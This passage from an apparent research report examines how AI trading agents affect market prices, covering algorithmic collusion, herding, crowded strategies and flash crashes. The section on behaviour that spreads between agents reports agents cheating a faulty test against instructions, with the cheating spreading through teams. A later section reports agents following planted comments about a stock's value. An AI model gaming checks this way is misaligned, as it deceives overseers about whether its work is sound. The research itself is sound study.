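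An experiment by the US Securities and Exchange Commission supports Weller's result. The agency increased the smallest allowed price step for randomly chosen stocks. Algorithmic trading in those stocks fell, their prices anticipated earnings results better, and visits to the companies' online filings increased. Random selection rules out earlier differences between the stocks as the explanation, but a larger price step also affects human traders, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms.

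Most of these programs couldn't read a company's accounts and judge its prospects. LLM agents can, so they could do the research that earlier programs discouraged. Sheng and colleagues (2026), cited by Galanis, found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned higher returns, which is consistent with this. But the returns may have another cause, such as better-run funds adopting AI first. If the returns do come from research, Grossman and Stiglitz's model implies that they will shrink as more funds adopt the same tools, because prices will then contain more of what the tools find.

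### Programs that learn to hold back

Informed traders can keep information out of the price by trading on it cautiously. Each purchase raises the price of the next one, so informed traders would earn more as a group if they all bought less, but competition normally prevents this. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) show in simulations that trading programs can learn this restraint without any agreement or communication, which economists call tacit collusion.

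The programs use a kind of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. Each keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every possible order in every situation it distinguishes. It usually places the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each round it updates the estimate for the order it placed:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

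Here α sets how quickly the program learns and δ how much it values future profit.

In a simplified example of what the programs can gain, two of them have data showing that a $100 share is worth $110. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought by each program | Final price | Profit of each program |
|---|---|---|
| 3,333 and 3,333 | $106.67 | $11,111 and $11,111 |
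| 2,500 and 2,500 | $105.00 | $12,500 and $12,500 |
| 3,750 and 2,500 | $106.25 | $14,063 and $9,375 |

Competition leads to the top row, where neither program can gain by changing only its own order. If both buy fewer shares, as in the middle row, they earn more, and the price ends up $5 below the share's worth instead of $3.33. But either program could then make an extra $1,563 by buying 3,750 shares while the other keeps its order small.

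Dou and colleagues identify two ways restraint can survive this temptation. One is punishment. If the price is $106.25 instead of the expected $105, a program can buy more aggressively in the following rounds. When the programs return to 3,333 shares each, the one that abandoned restraint earns $1,389 less per round than it would have under continued restraint, so two rounds of punishment outweigh its gain. The programs can do this without communicating or planning, as long as they have learned to react to unexpected prices.

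Punishment works only if programs can tell from prices who has been buying. If other people's random orders often move the price by several dollars, a program can infer very little from a price of $106.25. In the simulations, this kind of collusion appears when there is little random trading and many investors whose orders don't depend on information about the asset's worth.

Under other conditions, the programs trade too cautiously because of a flaw in how they learn, which Dou and colleagues call "over-pruning bias". Suppose random purchases add $6 to the price in one round. A program that bought 3,750 shares while the other bought 2,500 loses $8,438. If both had bought 2,500, each would have lost $2,500. After such a loss, the program may stop placing large orders, and so never get the results that would show the loss was bad luck. After a lucky gain on a large order, it repeats the order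 and soon learns what such orders earn on average. Errors that make its orders too small therefore last longer than errors that make them too large. If all the programs learn this way, they all place orders that are too small, and the price reflects less of their information.

Better AI would probably affect the two mechanisms differently. A company that noticed its program traded too cautiously could increase its profit by correcting the flaw, and an LLM agent might avoid the flaw by calculating the expected profit. Punishment could survive such improvements, because even a program that predicted the consequences of its trades perfectly would have a reason to avoid being punished.

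Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" when there is no agreement or intent. The distinction matters if a court has to decide whether anyone did something wrong, but it doesn't affect the accuracy of the price, which is $105 in the example whatever we call the programs' behavior.

A more serious objection is that simulated learners differ from real trading firms. Yang (2025), in a discussion of the paper, notes that the simulations examine how the programs behave once their learning has stabilized. In a real market, rivals enter and leave, staff rewrite programs that earn too little, and conditions may change before the programs can learn restraint. The high-frequency firms on Nasdaq earned only about 43 cents per $10,000 traded, before most of their costs, which Brogaard and colleagues take as a sign of reasonable competition.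 But the data are from 2008 and 2009 and don't show whether any of the firms' programs learned by trial and error. The simulations would be more realistic if many firms used the same learning software and left it to run.

Similar problems can arise among market makers. Galanis cites experiments by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which algorithmic market makers struggled to learn competitive prices. In New York in 2003, traders who posted offers kept more revenue per trade than before, even though the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Hendershott and colleagues suggest this was because the best early algorithms had few competitors.

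A wide gap also keeps small pieces of information out of the price. Suppose an analyst concludes that a $100 share is worth $100.30. If market makers sell at $100.10, the analyst can buy and make 20 cents a share. If they have learned to charge $100.40, the analyst doesn't trade, and the market makers never find out that $100 was too low.

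## Herding and crowded strategies

If fifty AI agents sell the same stock within an hour, they may have copied one another, read the same report, or followed the same strategy, such as selling any stock that falls below its monthly average. The price drops in every case, but the remedies differ. Hiding each agent's choice until the others have chosen prevents copying, but it doesn't help if they have all read the same false report. In that case, they need other sources or somebody to check the report. If the agents share a strategy, they probably own the same stocks and may all have to sell at once, so smaller positions and less borrowing would help more.

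Economists call it intentional herding when people copy each other, and unintentional herding when they act alike because they share signals or constraints. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) notes that a shared response to real news need not be irrational.

### How a cascade starts

Copying others can be rational and still waste most of what a group knows. Abhijit Banerjee showed this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In their models, people choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

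Suppose people take turns announcing whether they think a bill will pass, and the odds start out even. Each person has a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time. The first person follows their own clue. The second does too, because if the two clues conflict, they cancel out, and the second person breaks the tie with their own. The first two answers therefore both reveal the speakers' clues.

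If both answers are "pass", the third person knows of two clues for passing. Even if their own clue points to failure, the count is two to one, so they also say "pass". The fourth person learns nothing about the third clue from that answer, so they are in the same position, as is everyone after them. This is called an information cascade. If the first two answers differ, they cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

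The line therefore settles on an answer as soon as a pair agrees. Both members of a pair are right 49 percent of the time and both are wrong 9 percent of the time. The probability that the line settles on the right answer is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent, even if the line is endless. On average the cascade starts after 3.4 answers, and later clues have no effect on the answers people give. In a secret ballot, a majority of 101 such people would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

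Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in the line can work out that the crowd has a 16 percent chance of being wrong, so a person with a 90 percent reliable clue would rationally contradict it. But when participants share an error, the group may not have the information needed to correct it.

### Why a moving price helps

Now suppose the people in the line trade a contract that pays $100 if the bill passes. A dealer sets the price at the contract's expected value, given all trades so far. As in the earlier example with traders A, B and C, a first purchase raises the price from $50 to $70. A second trader with an unfavorable clue would value the contract at only $50 and sell, so another purchase would reveal a favorable clue. After any series of trades, the price already reflects all the earlier clues, so each new trade reveals the trader's own clue and no cascade can start.

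This protection depends on the price moving as far as the trades justify. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, describe a market where it moves too little, based on a model by Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky. The dealer thinks there is only a 15 percent chance that there is any news, and so treats most trades as noise. Traders with clues know that there is news and that nearly all the other traders have clues too. In this market, two purchases raise the price to only about $58. A trader with an unfavorable clue still thinks the contract is worth $69 and buys it, so the purchase no longer reveals the trader's clue.

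When the price is fixed, a cascade starts once purchases outnumber sales by two, as in the line of people. A public poll or a displayed crowd forecast has the same weakness, because participants pay nothing to agree with it. Even a freely moving price gives little protection if traders earn money by predicting the next price, as in the experiments where Gemini followed a bubble.

### Whether LLMs follow the crowd more than people

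Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify market swings (Treasury & Risk, 2025). Hansen and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, tested this by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In place of the professionals, Hansen and Lee used agents based on four LLMs, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3. Participants said what they would do with a favorable clue and with an unfavorable one, which showed whether the clue affected their decisions. The table gives the figures from the 2026 version of Hansen and Lee's study.

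| Share of decisions | Professionals | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Dealer knows there is news** | | |
| Follow own clue | 46% | 61% |
| Follow the majority regardless of clue | 5% | 0% |
| **Dealer is unsure** | | |
| Follow own clue | 51% | 97% |
| Follow the majority regardless of clue | 6% | 0% |
| Following the majority would have paid | 40% | 37% |

The LLM agents herded less than people, but mostly because they overlooked the information in other traders' choices. In one market, the price was $62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth $30 given an unfavorable clue, and chose to sell. If it had also considered the other trades, it would have valued the asset at about $83. Reasoning this way keeps traders from starting a cascade, but also from building on one another's information.

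When Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding would pay, the agents herded in 47 percent of decisions and their average profit roughly quadrupled. In simulations of longer markets, traders who herded whenever it paid usually brought the price to its correct value sooner, but the price occasionally got stuck at a wrong value. The four models Hansen and Lee tested are from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models seem better at inferring facts from prices, based on markets run by Galanis, so they may also herd more.

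In a different setting, LLMs followed the crowd much more than people did. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a well-known experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Each AI agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Only some agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. The researchers ran many separate groups with each of 13 models to see whether the same songs would win every time.

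On the researchers' measure, seeing the counts shifted the LLMs' recommendations from their independent choices about nine times as much as it had shifted people's. When the list also put popular songs first, the shift was about four times as large as people's. Human choices drifted back toward the better-liked songs in 15 of 16 groups, but the LLM groups' choices did not consistently do so. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when popular songs came first.

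The comparison with people is rough, since the people heard the songs and the LLMs only read the lyrics. The two experiments also gave agents very different reasons to trust their own judgment. Hansen and Lee's agents had a clue of known accuracy and could calculate with it. The agents in the song experiment had only a preference among unfamiliar lyrics, which is much vaguer, and they lost nothing by recommending a popular song. LLMs may therefore rely on their own information when it comes as a number and follow the crowd otherwise. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and many real forecasting questions fall between these two cases.

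The size of the crowd also matters. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but shared it far more often when 20 of 100 had. Responding to the larger number makes sense if the 20 contacts decided independently, but not if they are copies of one model.

However, agents built on one model don't always act alike. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated investors who could withdraw early from a fund. Each withdrawal hurts those who stay, so in theory the investors in a fund of middling quality could either all stay or all leave. LLM agents with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated much better, but when the fund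 could default, they withdrew too often even from good funds, because a few bad experiences had taught them not to stay.

### Behavior that spreads between agents

The strongest evidence that AI agents adopt one another's behavior comes from a programming experiment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could report the fault or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

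Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw one still cheated. Warnings from honest agents reduced copying more. After one agent had cheated, 61 of 80 others followed without a warning, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time.

Vaid did not study markets, and the results may not carry over to them. An agent that copies a trade usually gets a worse price than the first trader did, whereas a copied cheat works as well as the original. In markets too, though, testing an agent alone can probably give a poor idea of how it will behave in a group.

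*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of AI traders at live market prices. The study gave 200 agents, running on four models, imaginary accounts of $100,000 each for seven trading days in October 2026. Each group had ten agents running on the same model. In some groups, agents could read each other's messages or notes, while in one group per model they had no contact. The isolated groups show how much agents would act alike without copying each other.

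The agents acted very much alike. All 50 agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten that had no contact with anyone. Five of those ten bought in the same second. An outside observer might easily have mistaken this for herding.

Communication still made a difference for two of the models. Excluding a fund that tracks the whole market, pairs of DeepSeek agents had on average 14 percent of their money in the same stocks when isolated, and 30 to 40 percent in groups that communicated. Agents sold more in sync when they communicated, with all four models. Between 40 and 91 percent of sales in communicating groups came within half an hour of a groupmate's sale of the same stock, compared with 14 to 53 percent in isolated groups.

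Agents copied each other's words faster than each other's trades. Each morning the system started agents in an order unrelated to their earlier results, so whether an agent saw a groupmate's new message depended on chance. Seeing the message made an agent about 7 percentage points more likely to repeat an eight-word phrase from it, but had no detectable effect on that morning's trades. Trading rules took one to four days to spread through a group. There was only one group for each combination of model and type of contact, so some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. The trades were also imaginary and couldn't move prices, so the experiment shows how selling might become synchronized but not how that would affect a market.

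### When everyone reads the same thing

Agents in one of those groups also spread old news as if it were new. One noted that an attack in Kuwait had killed six American soldiers and gave this as a reason to keep its energy stocks. Another repeated the news within minutes. A third checked and found that the attack had happened seven months earlier, but the first agent kept describing it as new in its notes even after receiving the correction.

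*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harm shared information can do when it is wrong. In the paper's simulated market, a stock's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90, and agents could see a figure for this value. As LLM agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the value more closely. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments saying that the figure was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only LLM agents in the market, the average pricing error increased to between five and seven times the baseline.

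The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested obedience. Still, the error grew as LLM agents made up more of the market, because they all sold for the same reason.

Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models traded more alike, even after they removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between price and value. Coming from the same company made no clear difference to how alike two models traded. The study compared only seven models, and each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide. If the pattern holds, better models would make prices more accurate on most days but less accurate when a convincing falsehood circulates.

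### Similar strategies in currency markets

Traders with the same strategy can make prices more accurate, as they have in currency markets. *Rise of the machines* used records from September 2003 to December 2007 that identify whether a person or a program was on each side of a trade. These records make it possible to estimate how similar the programs' strategies were. If programs do half of the buying and half of the selling, random matching would make a quarter of all trades program-to-program. But programs that are all trying to buy euros at the same moment can't trade with one another, so a share below a quarter suggests similar strategies.

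This kind of evidence suggests that the programs' strategies were highly correlated and less varied than human traders' strategies. Yet as algorithmic trading grew, gaps between the three exchange rates became rarer, and short-term price movements became harder to predict from earlier ones, another sign of efficiency. Volatility did not clearly rise. This is the best evidence that traders can act alike without damaging prices.

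The likely reason is that trades against such a gap close it, and the programs then stop. People also still supplied much of the information. The 2012 version of *Rise of the machines* reports that trades started by people explained more of the movement in exchange rates than trades started by programs did. The result might be different in a market where similar programs also did most of the research. The finding also concerns the average day, so similar strategies could still do great harm on rare days.

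### August 2007

One such episode hit American stocks in the week of August 6, 2007. Many hedge funds used computer models to pick hundreds of stocks to buy and hundreds to bet against by selling borrowed shares. The two halves balanced, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected the funds. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) lists reported month-to-date losses of 5 to 30 percent at some of the most consistently profitable of these funds.

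The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of this type, which bought the previous day's losing stocks and bet against the winning ones. The last column below applies the strategy's returns to a hypothetical fund with $100 of its own money that holds $400 of stocks and bets against another $400.

| Date | Return of the strategy | Gain or loss of the fund |
|---|---|---|
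| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −$4.6 |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −$11.3 |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −$11.4 |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +$23.7 |

A fund that kept all its positions would have lost less than $4 over these four days. One that halved them on Thursday night would have gained only about $12 on Friday and lost more than $15 overall.

Khandani and Lo think the losses spread in the following way:

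- A large fund or bank had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgage investments, and closed its stock positions.
- Selling the stocks it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had bet against pushed those prices up. Funds with similar positions lost money on both, although nothing had changed at the companies.
- Those losses led other funds to cut their own positions, which moved prices further the same way.
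- When the selling ended, prices largely returned to where they had been.

This account rests on simulations and public data, and Khandani and Lo call it tentative. But it explains why the losses fell almost entirely on funds of this type while the wider market was calm on Tuesday and Wednesday. The quick rebound also suggests that prices had moved because of forced selling, not because investors had learned something about the companies. Later, using records of individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2011) traced the main wave of selling to Monday, August 6, between the market's opening and 1 p.m. They also concluded that, starting on Wednesday, market makers temporarily withdrew money just when buyers were needed.

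The strategy had become more dangerous as it became more popular. In 1995 the simulated version earned 1.38 percent a day before costs, but by 2007 its daily return had fallen to 0.13 percent, partly because of competition. Funds borrowed more to keep their returns up, so a smaller price change could force them to sell. The simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing.

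Borrowing and holding time explain much of the contrast between the stock funds and the currency programs. A currency arbitrage can be over in seconds. The stock funds held overlapping positions with borrowed money, so a fund that had to sell could push the others into selling too. Using models from different companies wouldn't have prevented this if the models had picked the same stocks.

AI trading could become crowded in the same way. In Henning and colleagues' laboratory markets, LLM traders' strategies varied less than people's. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens with real money. In the largest wave of selling, they made 438 sales of one token, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents. The agents ran on the same Qwen model, had similarly structured instructions and could see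 the same market data. The study had no isolated group for comparison, so it is unclear how many would have sold anyway.

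## Flash crashes

The forced selling of August 2007 lasted most of a week. In a flash crash, a price plunges or jumps within minutes or seconds, without news that would explain it, and then returns most of the way. People can rarely react in time, so much depends on how they have set up their trading programs.

### How one sale sets off others

A large sale uses up the highest buy orders in an exchange's order book first, so the price falls. Many trading programs have risk limits that make them sell their holdings or cancel their buy orders once the price has fallen by a certain amount. Both leave fewer buy orders in the book, so the next sale lowers the price further than it otherwise would, which may trigger another program's limit.

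Suppose buyers want 100 shares at each whole-dollar price from $100 downward, and a fund sells 300 shares for whatever it can get. The sale uses up the orders at $100, $99 and $98, so the highest remaining buy order is at $97. Five programs will each sell 100 shares when the price falls to its limit. In one market all five limits are $97, and in another they are $97, $95, $93, $91 and $89.

| Highest remaining buy order | Same limit | Different limits |
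|---|---|---|
| After the fund's sale | $97 | $97 |
| After the programs react by selling | $92 | $96 |
| If the programs had also placed half the buy orders, and cancel them at their limits | $87 | $96 |

Five programs with the same limit all sell at once, and in the last row they also remove half the buy orders they need in order to sell. If their limits differ, one program sells while the other four are still willing to buy.

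This comparison is a little unfair because the shared limit is also strict. If all five programs used $93, the average of the different limits, the 300-share sale would trigger none of them. A 700-share sale would take the price to $83 in either market, including the effect of the cancellations. But programs with different limits would sell in stages, and new buyers might arrive in between, whereas with a shared $93 limit the price would fall the last $10 all at once.

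### May 6, 2010

The best-documented flash crash hit American share markets on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. It started in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The two responsible regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report on it. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the report at length and add their own analysis of E-mini trades by more than 15,000 accounts. In Eastern time, the events ran as follows:

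- 2:32 p.m.: A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owns. The program aims for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- 2:32 to 2:41: High-frequency firms and other traders buy the contracts. Some of them sell the matching shares at the same time, which carries the pressure into the stock market.
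- 2:41 to 2:45:27: High-frequency firms start selling too, and the E-mini falls by more than 5 percent. In the last 14 seconds these firms trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but add only about 200 to their combined holdings.
- 2:45:28: Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 percent of the amount that morning. An automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds.
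- 2:45:33: Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to rise.
- Until 3:00: Many individual stocks and funds keep falling, partly because small investors have left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.
- 3:08: The E-mini is almost back to where it was before the drop.

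The 9 percent rule made the fund's program sell faster just when buyers were disappearing. If two high-frequency firms pass 10,000 contracts back and forth, the program counts those trades as volume and sells another 900 contracts, even though no new buyer has arrived. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. According to the regulators, an earlier sale of that size, whose orders also depended on price and time, took more than five hours.

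The high-frequency firms could not have absorbed such a sale. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts that day or in the three days before. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Shortly before the halt, the high-frequency accounts aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the usual relationship between price changes and these accounts' holdings did not change while the price was falling, so the accounts were trading much as they had on the previous three days. But programs that keep to a normal day's limits are of little help when a sale is many times larger than those limits. The data contain only completed trades, so they don't show how many buy orders the firms cancelled.

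### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' report treats the fund's sale as the trigger, but others have disputed how much it mattered, and Kirilenko and colleagues summarize several rival studies. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, in which case it would not have pushed the price down directly. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades, found that half its sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. Another study found signs of abnormal trading in the hours before the crash, so the market may already have been fragile at 2:32.

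CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, defended its market by pointing out that E-mini prices moved much less than the price of a fund tracking the same index. At the height of the crisis, between about 2:45 and 2:50, the futures' price range was as little as a fifth of the fund's. But nearly all of those five minutes came after the halt, when futures were already recovering, so the comparison covers little of the period before the halt, when almost all the buy orders disappeared.

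In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders and cancels them before anyone can accept them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. On May 6, 2010, the day of the crash, Sarao used a program to keep large sell orders just above the market price. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. By the authorities' account, he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall.

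These explanations can all be partly right. False sell orders may have discouraged buyers, the fund's program then sold too fast, and the high-frequency firms reached their limits. Nobody can rerun the afternoon with one of these factors removed to see how much it mattered.

### Treasuries in 2014

On October 15, 2014, the price of US government bonds (Treasuries) jumped and fell back. Traders usually follow a bond's yield, the annual return to a buyer, which goes down when the price goes up. At 8:30 a.m. the government published retail sales figures that were slightly worse than expected. A surprise of that size would normally lower the ten-year yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but the yield fell 0.11 points in 25 minutes.

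The stranger movement came an hour later, without any news. Between 9:33 and 9:39 the yield fell from 2.02 to 1.86 percent, so the price rose by roughly 1.4 percent. By 9:45 the yield was back up to 1.99 percent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint staff report with four other agencies, examined individual firms' trade and order records from those minutes.

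Firms that trade their own money almost entirely by program made 73.5 percent of the trades in ten-year notes while the price was rising. Some of their programs kept offering to buy and sell at nearly the same price, though in smaller amounts, which probably explains why the price never skipped a level. Others bought aggressively as the price rose and added to positions they already had. Banks that dealt in Treasuries widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for short periods they offered almost nothing for sale. The volume of waiting orders dropped to about a fifth of its average for that time of day.

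Even the end of the rise may have had little to do with anyone's opinion of the economy. Futures traders could see only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the order book. At about 9:39 the rising price brought some large sell orders into view, and the price began to fall at that moment, though most of those orders never traded.

The agencies found no single cause, such as an enormous order or a typing mistake, and no group of traders changed its holdings by much during the twelve minutes. They could not determine whether an unusual wave of cancelled orders had contributed. Their data left out trades between dealers and customers, as well as related markets such as interest-rate swaps, so some of the explanation may lie there.

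### Sterling in 2016

Just after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, the pound fell by about 9 percent against the dollar. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) reconstructs the fall from one trading platform's records. Shortly before 12:07 a.m., the ten best price levels on each side of the order book contained about £60 million in orders. By 17 seconds past 12:07, there were almost no orders to buy pounds. The order book refilled after about half a minute, then emptied again shortly after 12:09.

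Based on the pound's earlier behavior, Noss and colleagues estimated that the recorded orders should have moved the price by 1 to 3 percent, which fits the first drop of 1.8 percent but not the rest of the fall. The platform handles only 5 to 10 percent of trading between pounds and dollars, so heavy selling elsewhere could explain some of the gap. A shortage of buyers could explain much of the remainder. An automatic pause in sterling futures may have worsened the fall, because some market makers are thought to rely on futures prices to price the currency itself.

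Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looked at about 30,000 trades in currency derivatives, contracts whose value depends on exchange rates. According to the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018), investment banks and other dealers cut their trading from a normal £32 million per second to £0.2 million. The "normal" figure is an average over the whole day, and trading is always light around midnight, so the comparison exaggerates the drop. But the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices also grew to 60 times its usual size. The share of trading by hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders rose from 35 to 98 percent, but they didn't buy enough to stop the pound's fall.

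The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks, also blamed a combination of factors. Its *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) lists the time of day, stop-loss orders, and sales by traders protecting themselves against losses on options. It adds that some staff on duty had less expertise in judging which algorithms suited the conditions. The Independent reports that the BIS could not rule out a trader's typing error but found no "hard evidence" of one.

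| | US share futures, 2010 | US Treasuries, 2014 | Sterling, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the move | Over 5% down | About 1.4% up | About 9% down |
| Time to the extreme price | 4½ minutes | 6 minutes | About 40 seconds |
| Time until most of it had reversed | About 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Trigger | Probably the fund's sale | Unknown | Unknown |

All three crashes happened in some of the world's busiest markets, so high daily volume does not guarantee that there will be buyers in a particular minute. The evidence that algorithms in general are to blame is weaker. In 2014 some programs traded in the direction the price was moving while others kept the market functioning, and in 2016 banks withdrew the most.

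### When a brief error does lasting harm

Flash crashes are mainly evidence that markets are fragile. The prices they produce are badly wrong but rarely last long enough to mislead many people. Currency markets are open for about 374,000 minutes a year, so if the pound were 9 percent too low for ten of them and exactly right for the rest, its average error over the year would be about 0.0002 percent. Weller's finding that prices contain less information for up to a month before earnings reports matters far more to someone who uses prices to learn about companies.

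A wrong price can do permanent harm if a contract depends on it. The Independent reports that the pound traded at $1.26 on October 6, 2016, $1.15 at the bottom of the crash and $1.24 after the rebound. By the following January, its lowest price outside the crash was about $1.20. Suppose a prediction market had offered a contract that paid $1 if the pound traded below $1.18 before the end of 2016. The contract would have paid only because of the crash, which lasted a few minutes in the middle of the night.

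It might also have been unclear what the lowest price was. BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound* reports a fall of more than 12 percent on some platforms, which would put the low near $1.11. The BIS says those drafting a code of conduct for currency traders had taken up how to determine a flash crash's low point. As with Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts, settling on an average price would have avoided most of this trouble. Ten minutes at 9 percent below the usual price would lower a 24-hour average by only 0.06 percent.

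Forced sales also turn a temporary pricing error into a permanent loss, as they did in August 2007. Suppose a fund buys $100 worth of pounds with $8 of its own money and a $92 loan. When the pound falls 9 percent, the holding is worth $91, and the lender sells it to recover the loan. The fund has lost its $8 and still owes $1, even if the pound recovers ten minutes later. An investor who hadn't borrowed could have held the pounds until the price recovered. The crash also hurt companies outside finance. BSI Economics estimates that the British retailer Sports Direct lost £15 million, or about 5 percent of its net profit.

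Cancelling trades after a flash crash helps only some of the people who lost money. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from the price at 2:40 p.m. Someone whose stop-loss order had sold a $40 stock for $10 got the stock back, but someone whose order had sold it for $20 did not.

The third danger is that other programs treat the wrong price as news. On only three days since 1998 had the ten-year Treasury yield moved further within a day than it did on October 15, 2014, each time after an important policy announcement. A program that had learned from this history would have had good reason to think that something important had happened. An LLM agent might also search for an explanation and find a plausible one, such as a worrying speech. If it repeated that explanation to other agents, the story could outlast the price movement, much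 as the old report of an attack in Kuwait persisted among the agents that Fayaz and colleagues studied.

### Official warnings about similar AI models

Central bankers have begun to worry that AI agents will set off flash crashes by trading alike. In February 2025, Michael Barr warned about herding. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

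Three more warnings followed in November. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buy and sell orders, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee then examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. In the United States, Barr spoke about traders who use a few AI models trained on overlapping data. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) adds that he expects agents to be able to move deposits faster than banks can respond.

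Some official warnings about AI and financial stability concern a different problem. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, and American and Canadian supervisors are concerned about high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks. The first two would be dangerous even if no AI agents traded.

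The fears about AI agents have some evidence behind them, but most of it comes from experiments:

| Concern | What researchers have observed | What officials fear |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trade alike | Agents on one model made the same trade within seconds of each other, with imaginary money in one study and real money in another | Agents amplify a fall in a major market |
| Buyers disappear under stress | Banks and trading firms cut back their orders in 2014 and 2016 | AI agents do the same, all at once |
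| Programs collude | Simulated programs learned to hold back their trades | Real trading agents do so |
| Agents speed up runs | In a simulated fund, only some LLM agents withdrew early | Agents empty bank accounts before the bank can react |

Nobody seems to have traced a flash crash in a major market to LLM agents. The currency programs acted alike without raising volatility, which is a reason not to assume that similar trading always destabilizes markets.

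LLM agents would probably play a different part in a flash crash than the programs of 2010 did. An agent that takes a minute to read and reason would have missed the pound's fall, and if it then judged the price too low, its purchases would have helped the recovery. The orders that agents set in advance may be more dangerous. Suppose 10,000 investors ask one AI model where to place a stop-loss order, and it suggests 10 percent below the current price to nearly all of them. Their orders would be at similar prices, like the five programs with the same limit, and the broker's ordinary software would execute them within milliseconds once the price fell that far.

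## Rules that keep aggregation informative

A broker could make those 10,000 stop-loss orders less dangerous by spreading them over a range of prices. If one model casts 10,000 votes in a poll, spreading them out wouldn't help, because they share the same error no matter when they are cast. An organizer therefore has to know which kind of failure they face before choosing a rule, and nearly every rule reduces accuracy, privacy or speed.

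### Weighting forecasters that share errors

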